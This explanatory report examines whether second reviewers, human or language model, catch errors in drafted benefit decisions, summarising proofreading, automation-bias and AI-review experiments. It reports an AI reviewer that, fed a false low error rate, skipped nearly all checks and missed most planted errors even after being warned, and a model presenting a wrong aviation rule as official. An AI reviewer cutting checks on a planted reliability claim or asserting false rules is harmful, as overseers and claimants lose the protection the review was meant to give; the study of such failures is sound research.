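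In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if the decision is issued with it. Checking then saves time overall only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, which is 5 divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error. Above that rate, the reviewer should check each draft just long enough to bring the share with an undiscovered error down to 0.85%. This takes about 11 minutes a draft if 8% of drafts are wrong, as in the examples above, and about 4 minutes if 2% are wrong. Either way, about 85 in 10,000 decisions are issued with an error. Better drafts therefore shorten the review without making the issued decisions more accurate, until so few drafts are wrong that checking no longer saves time.

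This result holds only if the reviewer knows the true error rate. Suppose 8% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes it is 2%. The reviewer then spends 4 minutes on each draft instead of 11, and about 339 errors get through instead of 85. The office's time records show a saving of about 7 minutes a draft, but after counting the later effects of the missed errors, the office has a net loss of about 8 minutes a draft. When errors are common enough, overestimating the reliability of drafts by a factor of ten causes nearly five times as much loss as underestimating it by the same factor.

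An agency can create this kind of false belief by treating its overturn rate as its error rate. In the second example, reviewers who saw the system advice changed 3.9% of decisions, although 8% were wrong. If managers tell them that only 3.9% of drafts contain errors, they have a reason to look less carefully. They will then catch fewer errors, and next year's overturn rate will make the drafts look even better.

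A reviewer's effort also depends on who bears the loss from an error. When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, much of the loss falls on the claimant, and a reviewer whose managers count only cleared cases may hardly notice it. If the reviewer treats an escaped error as a loss of 60 minutes instead of 600, the threshold for checking drafts rises to 10%. With 8% of drafts wrong, the reviewer would then have no reason to check any of them. Sharing the task with a drafter may reduce effort further, through social loafing.

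The exact figures depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with review time. When Lijo tried other patterns, the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as drafts improved, but a reviewer who trusted the drafts too much still never let fewer errors through. Mrs Brandt sees a more serious limitation in the assumption that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find the error, since a reviewer could study the summary for half an hour without learning what is on page 41.

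### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested two predictions of the model on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. One was that checking increases in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate. The other was that a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much works faster and lets more errors through.

Each draft was a short brief with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The AI reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

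In the first experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate in each of 120 reviews. On average the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted, but individual reviews did not show the model's gradual increase. In 96% of them the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, about three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half included all nine, and from 10% upwards all of them did. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate experiment. The reviewer seems to have worked out whether a full check was worthwhile, then made all nine lookups or none. Nine lookups also caught every planted error, so the experiment could not test the prediction that a constant share of errors escapes even a sensible reviewer.

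The second experiment used 40 drafts, of which 30% contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it checked at least part of every draft and caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% contained an error, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Based on the time values in its instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later. The reviewer still corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it had not become more willing to accept figures it could see were wrong.

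The test involved one language model whose instructions stated its costs, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people. An official who approves benefit letters isn't given such costs and may respond quite differently to a reported error rate. But the test suggests that agencies using a language model as a reviewer can do harm by giving it a wrong figure for how reliable the drafts are.

A warning did little to prevent this. In a further set of reviews, Lijo gave the reviewer the same false 3% figure but told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer missed 7 of the 12 errors. Lijo compares this with work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on language models that review code. Removing misleading information restored those models' ability to find faults, but warning them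 about it did not.

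## Experiments on people and language models checking their own work

The dependence levels in the previous section rest on expert judgement. Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers who plant an error in a text know where it is and can count how many reviewers find it. They have run such tests on people and, more recently, on language models. However, the tests used essays, logic problems, computer code and scientific papers instead of benefit files. How far a result applies to Mrs Brandt's claim depends on whether the test error resembles one a caseworker would make.

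### Proofreading one's own text

Writers often complain that they overlook their own mistakes because they read what they meant to write. Psychologists tested this in 1993. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life, took a 20-minute break, and then proofread either their own essay, a stranger's essay that they had first studied in a correct version, or a stranger's essay that they had never seen. One of the errors turned "student life" into "student like".

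In one experiment, people found fewer errors in their own essays than in essays they had never seen, but they found more errors in a stranger's essay if they had studied it beforehand. After repeating the experiment with a two-week break, the researchers concluded that authors probably do worse because they know their text extremely well, rather than because they wrote it.

Three experiments published in 2005 measured how quickly and accurately people proofread after becoming familiar with the material in different ways, such as typing out a passage or writing an essay based on it. Every kind of familiarity made them faster, but they became more accurate only if they had not composed anything themselves. If officials behave the same way, drafters who approve their own letters will finish sooner than a colleague would, but will not find more errors. A manager who looks only at processing times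 would then prefer self-review.

A team that tracked readers' eye movements in 2022 did not confirm that people find fewer errors in their own writing than in other people's. Its first experiment found no such effect. In the second, participants studied their own essays until they were overly familiar with them, which should have strengthened the effect, but it remained weak and was not statistically significant. People who spent more time on a text found more errors, whoever had written it. They also missed wrong words more often than misspellings, which is a problem for decision letters because spelling checkers already catch misspellings.

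*Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* reports a result in the opposite direction. In the study, 36 people wrote an essay and then searched for a particular letter of the alphabet in their own text and in a stranger's. They missed the letter less often in their own text. But searching for a letter does not require noticing that anything is wrong, so this is only weak evidence about finding errors.

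The 2022 experiments do not refute the 1993 finding, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance if it is small or there are few participants. Authors may be worse at proofreading their own text under some conditions, such as after a short break. But the effect stayed weak even when researchers tried to provoke it, so it is a poor reason for an agency to adopt a general rule against self-review.

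Software composed Mrs Brandt's refusal letter and the drafter rewrote one sentence, so the drafter seems closer to someone familiar with another person's text than to an author. Such familiarity helped proofreaders in 1993, but they had studied a correct version, so an error stood out as a change. Mrs Brandt's drafter had studied a faulty summary, and the letter matched it.

### Judging one's own argument

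*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people reviewed their own reasoning without knowing it. 237 Americans, recruited online, each solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down a reason. Immediately afterwards, they saw the problems again, with their earlier answer alongside an answer and argument attributed to another participant. They could keep their first answer or switch.

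On the fourth problem, the researchers swapped the labels. The participant's own answer and argument appeared as the other person's, and a different answer appeared as the participant's own. This was the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right. At the end, the researchers described the swap and asked who had noticed it. They left those people out of the main results, since anyone who recognised their own argument was not judging it as a stranger's.

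| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Of the rest, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |

So people were harsher on their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them, and they rejected the bad ones more often than the good ones. The second experiment tested whether seeing a problem twice would have had the same effect. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could change their minds. Of 164 people, 141 kept the quick answer to the problem that the researchers later manipulated. The second look helped little, since participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%).

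Excluding people who noticed the swap was cautious, because only about a third of them could say which problem the researchers had altered. But in the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed the swap, compared with 41% of those who had not. The results therefore describe a group that was worse at the problems than the participants as a whole.

The swap itself also raised the score. In the first experiment, the share of these participants with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. But most of them had been wrong and then saw the right answer presented as their own, so the share would have risen to about 51% even if they had rejected good and bad arguments equally often. They rejected 66% of the bad arguments and 41% of the good ones, which is better evidence that they could tell the two apart. These fresh readers' rejections of good arguments are the kind of false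 alarm that can cancel the benefit of a second check.

The result is also harder to use as an argument for a separate reviewer because participants believed they had reached a different answer from the one they were judging. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement makes people careful, and that people examine an argument only superficially when they already accept its conclusion, even if somebody else made it. If so, a second official who reads the summary and expects a refusal would be nearly as lenient as the drafter. One who had read the file first and leaned towards an award would examine the letter much more closely.

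Whether proofreading or reasoning is the better comparison depends on the caseworker's error. A wrong date or a misspelt street is a proofreading error. An error of law can be much closer to the logic problems. Suppose the summary had correctly reported Mrs Brandt's bad days, but the drafter had thought the rule required her to be unable to walk on any day, and so refused her. The screen would show everything needed to spot the mistake, and a sceptical colleague would have a good chance of catching it.

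Neither kind of experiment matches her case, where the error was one of fact. The refusal would be correct if she could walk 200 metres on most days, so even a severe critic would find nothing wrong with the argument. A critical reviewer helps only if scepticism leads them to doubt that premise and open the file.

### A model that reviews its own answer

Language models can also treat the same error differently depending on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted errors such as "1 + 1 = 3" either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Everything else was identical, so a model that corrected the user's error had the knowledge to correct its own.

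Tsui measured how much a model's success rate fell when the error was its own rather than a user's. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error but in 28% after its own, the fall is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Across 14 openly available models, the average fall was 64.5%. The fall was smaller in two commercial models from Anthropic, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

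Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap on average. Tsui attributes the gap to training, because the example answers used to train such models rarely contain self-corrections. None of the 14 models was trained to reason at length before answering. Training examples for that kind of model contain many self-corrections, so the gap may be smaller in the models an agency would buy today.

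These were planted errors, however. Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An agency that pastes a draft into a new conversation before asking the model to check it might therefore gain much less than the 64.5% suggests. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the remaining errors, but Tsui cannot tell how many.

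*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that weaker models make shallow errors that they can easily fix, while stronger models make deeper errors that resist self-correction. If that is right, an agency that buys a better drafting model will see fewer errors, but the same model will be less able to find those that remain.

### A fresh session and a second model

An agency that wants a language model to check its drafts can start a new session with the same model or use a different one. In the preprint *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song Tae-Eun, who works for a South Korean company, recommended a new session that receives only the finished text, without the conversation that produced it. Song's later preprint, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), compared this approach with review by other companies' models.

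Song used 30 Korean texts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all, including false statements, contradictions and missing parts. Claude reviewed the texts in several ways, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program compared their findings with the list of planted errors. The table gives averages per review. The reviewers in the last four rows were given only the text, not the request that had led to it.

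| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Every reviewer missed more than half of the errors. Claude's findings were somewhat more precise in a new session than in the same session, but it did not find more errors. Its combined score for precision and errors found was higher in the new session, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When Claude reviewed a second time in the same session, its combined score was significantly worse than in a new session. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its combined score was not significantly better than Claude's in a new session.

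Song then compared pairs of reviews. In the first round, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.

This could be because the second model was different or because it was better. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that may be due to chance. The 56.7% was also the best result for any mixed pair in Song's repeated runs, where the lowest was 44.7%.

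Even the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85, while two independent reviewers with the same individual results would have found about 96. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed, so their dependence was between the moderate and high levels described earlier.

The data have serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports. Song discarded one of the three rounds of same-session review because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The other records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can verify them. In the first round, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 new-session reviews in English, while the list of errors was in Korean. The matching program relied partly on shared words, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of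 adding GPT-5.4.

The results differed between code and tutorials, and a decision letter is more like a tutorial. Claude had the best combined score on code, but every version of the other three models beat every version of Claude on tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences were significant. Each model found between 35% and 58% of false statements but only 14% to 21% of missing parts, which suggests that a model reviewing a claim file may not notice that a hospital report is missing.

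A different model can also introduce new mistakes. By an automatic count, about 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models arose from gaps in those models' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a real tool or feature as non-existent. In a benefit office, a model trained before a change in the law might flag a correct reference to the new rule as an error.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared a wider range of AI reviewers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve systems on them. For the astrophysics papers, they also measured whether the systems found the same errors, using a correlation that is 1 if two systems catch exactly the same errors and 0 if they agree no more often than expected from their detection rates alone. The correlations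 ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Song's pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 falls within that range, at about 0.31 on the same measure.

Two of the strongest systems had a correlation of 0.27. One was Claude Code, an Anthropic product that can write and run programs, working with detailed instructions. The other was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with fixed checks for numbers, formulas and citations. Claude Code found 91% of numerical errors and Skepthical found 80%, and their correlation on these errors was about 0.04. At zero correlation, two reviewers with those rates would both miss about 2% of the errors. The systems differ in both method and model, so the result does not show that changing the model alone would produce such a low correlation.

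A reviewer other than the drafter can still miss most errors. With the same one-sentence instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A page of instructions that named the types of error to look for raised detection by 8 to 16 percentage points. But on copies without planted errors, the share of the models' objections that were false rose from 1–9% to 17–27%, and someone in the office would have to deal with those objections.

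### Errors that different models share

Because the errors in all these comparisons were planted, they leave out the ones the drafting model makes through gaps in its own knowledge. The drafting model should be worst at finding those errors, and another model can help find them only if it does not have the same gaps.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models make the same mistake when they answer independently. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger collection with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

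Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An agency that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less independence than it would expect from two different companies' models.

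Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to office work, in which 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. The researchers compared these ratings with their own and measured how much the models deviated in the same direction. For an average pair of models from different companies, the correlation between deviations was roughly 0.65. Some of this correlation may reflect disagreement with the human raters about what makes a good match, since no rating of a CV is objectively correct.

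These shared errors also distort quality figures. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers by comparing those answers with their own. When both models had made the same mistake, the judge marked the answer correct, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. If an agency uses a language model to estimate its drafting model's error rate, the estimate may be too low for the same reason.

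A second model can still help even if two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. The agreement rates from Kim and colleagues leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, whereas *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes them. As an invented example, suppose that at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, that both are wrong on 40 of these, and that they give the same wrong answer on 24. Their agreement rate is 60% (24 of 40) by the measure of Kim and colleagues and 24% (24 of 100) by the broader measure. The models give different answers to the other 76 questions, so an official who compared the answers could see that something needed checking.

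### Rules and documents from outside the draft

Changing the model cannot help when no model has learned the rule that the draft breaks. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in small experiments, each using five short computer programs with one planted error per program. When the errors were standard programming mistakes, Claude found all of them every time. Zietsman then used errors that broke the conventions of a particular trade, and had four AI products review each program five times.

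One program broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can never be the main diagnosis, and none of the 20 reviews found the error. Another program swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini found this error in all five of its reviews. The other three products missed it every time, and Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five of its reviews. Using a different model as the reviewer helped with the fuel error because Gemini had apparently learned that rule, but it didn't help with the coding error because apparently none of the four models had learned the rule.

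Zietsman chose the errors to test a hypothesis and calls the results directional. Two of the four products also used models from the same company. In one of the earlier experiments, the descriptions at the top of the programs gave away the correct conventions by mistake. Claude could compare the code with them, so Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to make the test work. A benefit agency, by contrast, would have to supply the relevant rule along with the draft, because much of its internal guidance may never have been public and a model would not have learned it in training.

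The agency may have to supply published law too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 recent models without giving them access to legal sources. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models wrote out their answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The answers still seemed to address the questions, so a reader without legal training might not notice the errors. The researchers consider it promising to base the models' answers on authoritative sources.

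The reviewer also needs the facts of the case, and access to them may not be enough. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted misreported what another paper had found. One system, Skepthical, has to fetch the cited papers and compare them with the claims it has selected. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the same papers, but according to its logs it never did.

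Skepthical had no such lead on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature in training. A claimant's file is more like the astrophysics papers, since no model will have been trained on Mrs Brandt's physiotherapy notes. Even on the astrophysics papers, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors, mostly because it had not selected the claims for checking. Looking up the 200 metres in Mrs Brandt's file would have led to page 41 and the rest of the physiotherapist's note.

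## Experiments on second reviewers working with automation

A new official has no earlier decision to defend, but may still miss the error in Mrs Brandt's refusal. They may put in less effort because the drafter has already looked at the file, may trust the drafter's conclusion, or may rely on the same faulty summary.

An agency needs to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ. It can counter low effort by telling reviewers how many errors each of them finds, and it can counter reliance on the drafter by hiding the draft. Neither measure corrects a faulty summary. Researchers can isolate low effort by comparing people who work alone with people who know they have a partner but cannot see what the partner does. They can isolate reliance on the first reviewer by showing that reviewer's findings to some second reviewers and hiding them from others. They measure reliance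 on advice by comparing how people handle the same cases with and without the advice.

Most of the experiments below lasted between one and two hours, and most participants were students who watched a simulated machine or searched images. No participant could lose a job over a missed error, and no claimant was harmed by one. An official might check more carefully than these students because of professional liability, or less carefully after six years of approving similar letters. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it would be in a benefit office.

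### Less effort when someone else is also checking

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by the psychologists Cymek, Jahn and Manzey at the Technische Universität Berlin, reports an experiment on shared checking in a simulated chemical plant. The 36 participants had to order chemicals, exchange coolant and supervise an automated system at the same time. The system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do. To check a diagnosis, participants had to click two buttons that revealed the raw readings. All 144 diagnoses, made over about 48 minutes, were correct, although the researchers had told participants that the system was not perfect.

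Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint result. They could not see each other's screens and were not supposed to talk. People who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner fully checked 85. As the session went on, those with a partner checked slightly less and those working alone slightly more. Since participants could not see their partner's findings, believing that someone else was checking was enough to make them check less.

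Each pair covered 125 diagnoses, 13 more than one person alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain of that size. Two people working independently, each checking as much as a person working alone, would have covered about 137. Most of the pairs' advantage also disappeared after the first eight minutes, which is a bad sign for an office where the same two officials share a task for years.

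Experiments that Manzey and other colleagues published in 2007 and 2013 had found the same drop in individual checking. Participants with a partner were also more likely to make errors of omission. But people working alone already checked so much that these experiments could not show whether a pair did better than one person.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two further experiments, in which the automation did fail. Participants again did several tasks at once, alone or with a partner. Some pairs were told that only the team's performance would count. Their members made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. The other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment. Their members checked about as much as people working alone and found about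 as many failures, so these pairs did have an advantage over one person.

A 25% drop in each person's detection rate would not usually cancel the benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 60%, the pair will find 84% if their misses are independent. With the same drop, the pair's advantage disappears only if someone working alone finds about 89% or more. The experiments may therefore have detected no advantage for pairs because people working alone found nearly every failure, because partners tended to miss the same ones, or because the advantage was too small to detect.

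Encouragingly, expecting feedback was enough to produce the effect. In many offices, though, the log records the reviewer's name but nobody tells reviewers which errors they missed. To give this feedback, an agency must first find the missed errors, for example by planting cases with known mistakes.

Telling reviewers that they are accountable may not be enough to improve their checks. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

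Social loafing could also limit the benefit of adding reviewers. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security. If each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three is more reliable than one person, but a larger crew eventually becomes less reliable. The result is theoretical, and no experiment described here tested a crew that large. It is still a reason for caution about Mrs Brandt's agency, where up to four officials may consider a claim and each can assume the others will read the file.

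### Seeing the first person's findings

In an approval queue, one person works after the other, and the reviewer usually sees what the drafter decided. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this kind of arrangement without software advice. Participants searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E among visual noise and misleading Fs. One image in ten contained an E, and there were 36 Es in total, nine in each quarter of the images.

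In one experiment, 60 people worked alone, as first inspectors, or as second inspectors who could not see their colleague's marks. In another, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a colleague but that Cymek had placed. The marks correctly identified every E in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. The table shows how many of nine Es participants found on average, over the whole session in the first experiment and in the last quarter in the second.

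| | Colleague's marks hidden | Colleague's marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| Pair together | 6.38 | 6.06 |

When the marks were hidden, Cymek found no sign of social loafing. Pairs found 71% of the Es, and people working alone found 40%. That is slightly better than the roughly 64% expected from two people who each find 40% independently. Pairs also made more false alarms, at 3.0 per session compared with 1.6, though both figures are low for 320 images.

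The visible marks had a smaller effect than Cymek expected. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly more than second inspectors. Second inspectors also found about as many of the unmarked Es as people working alone. They made significantly fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had become reluctant to add a mark where their colleague had placed none.

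Cymek calculated the result for pairs with visible marks by combining the second inspectors' finds with those of the real first inspectors, whose marks the second inspectors had never seen. The result therefore does not measure how well a pair does when the second person sees the first person's real but incomplete findings, as a reviewer in a benefit office would.

These pairs clearly outperformed individuals, while the pairs without individual feedback in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* did not, possibly because the image search was hard. People working alone missed more than half of the Es, so a second person had much to add. Participants also had only one task, and Cymek suggests that people may leave more to a partner when they have several. Mrs Brandt's reviewer has forty letters to approve that morning and is busy like the plant operators. But the reviewer would also have to find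 one sentence in a 64-page file, which is more like the image search.

Cymek also summarises earlier work with Manzey in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a highly reliable colleague's results checked much less and missed more defects, while those who saw no results checked as much as people working alone. This difference is better evidence that people rely on the first person's findings, although it comes from comparing separate experiments. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

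Another experiment, in which people checked a document for errors, more closely resembles approving a letter. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first person was less reliable. In a study of materials testing, researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced, although the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors found as many flaws as those who were not told this, perhaps because they could see how much the colleague had missed.

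The colleague's visible record therefore seems to affect second reviewers more than the colleague's reputation does. As in Lijo's model of checking, an official who has approved hundreds of sound letters from the same drafter has good reason to read the next one quickly, even if it is based on a faulty summary.

### The same advice in front of both people

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether two people are less prone to automation bias than one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail, along with an earlier one on the effect of the automated advice.

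In the earlier experiment, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks in which they followed a moving target and watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so the difference can be attributed to the advice. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, even though they knew that the gauges and map were always right.

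The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, an agency that withheld all system advice from its officials might prevent the errors the advice causes but make fewer correct decisions overall.

In Skitka's experiment on crews, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with the automated aid. In each pair, a "pilot" did the flight tasks and a "co-pilot" helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A companion study with trained pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

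This design cannot show why the co-pilot made so little difference. The co-pilots had other work, may have left the monitoring to the pilot, and had the same aid as the pilot. The aid is plausibly part of the explanation, because students working alone without it in the earlier experiment missed almost nothing.

Skitka also briefed students in three ways. Those told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect, and none of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them. Awareness of automation bias, on which the EU's AI Act relies, helped these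 students resist wrong advice, though they still followed more than 40% of it.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group saw marks supposedly made by a robot that had inspected the boards first, and the other worked without them. The researchers had prepared the marks themselves, covering every defect in the first three quarters of the images but leaving out five in the last quarter. Students who saw the marks found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

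The two groups spent about the same time on each image and looked at about the same share of it. The researchers suggest that students who inspected after the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. The design does not fully separate the effect of sharing a task with the robot from that of relying on its marks, and the comparison rests on only five defects. But if officials behave the same way, an agency cannot judge a review from its computer logs. A log could show that the reviewer of Mrs Brandt's claim kept page 41 open for four minutes, even though the reviewer was only looking for confirmation of the 200 metres.

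People can also discuss a case before deciding and question the advice together. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with 326 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, commercial risk-assessment software that several American states have used. After some practice cases, 93 people decided six cases alone, and the other 233 decided them in 92 small groups, discussing each case in a chatroom until they agreed. All participants could earn a bonus for correct predictions.

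Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate. COMPAS was right about only 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool from which cases were drawn, so the groups may have lost as much accuracy by following its wrong predictions as they gained by following its correct ones. When groups rejected a wrong prediction, they were more confident about it than individuals were.

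The chat records suggest that the software sometimes influenced groups by giving members a starting point for their own predictions or a way to settle a disagreement. If officials used software this way, a reviewer who had doubts about Mrs Brandt's refusal might drop them because the software and the drafter agreed. Mixing people with different views may not solve the problem. Groups whose members differed more in how they judged defendants followed COMPAS less often, but they were no more accurate. All the groups had the software, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion would have helped more without it.

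### Civil servants, police officers and teachers

Three experiments published in 2023 did not find that people, including civil servants, follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments tested members of the public, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants.

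In one of the experiments with members of the public, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers did not find the same pattern among the civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more aware of discrimination because of the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes.

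These results are less reassuring about a second reviewer than they may seem, because the experiments compared two sources of advice. Officials who followed both equally often would show no special bias towards algorithms, but they might trust a colleague's wrong draft as readily as a wrong proposal from the software. Two officials who share a prejudice about a group of claimants may also both accept the same wrong refusal, even if they would have questioned it for a claimant outside that group.

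*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of predictive policing software. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct the software when their own judgement is better, but not when both are wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who expects most claimants with arthritis to be able to walk 100 metres would find nothing surprising in Mrs Brandt's summary.

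In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested a task closer to review than those given to the civil servants and police officers, who were not checking a colleague's work. Twelve people with teaching experience assessed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Each expert first watched 12 videos and rated them on ten criteria without seeing the AI's ratings. The experts then saw those ratings with the AI's reasons, indicated on a five-point scale how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. Their instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its ratings.

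The experts did not know that the researchers had deliberately changed some of these ratings by at least two points out of five. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors, which gave 312 judgements. Experts caught the error in 44% of these judgements, meaning that they marked their agreement as 1 or 2. They also gave these low marks to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Two experts who each catch 44% of errors would together catch about 69% if their misses were independent.

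These conditions were better than those in most approval queues, because the experts had already formed their own view and knew to look for mistakes. Reviewers who see the advice from the start might do worse. But the 44% leaves out experts who gave a planted rating a neutral mark, and some of them may have had doubts.

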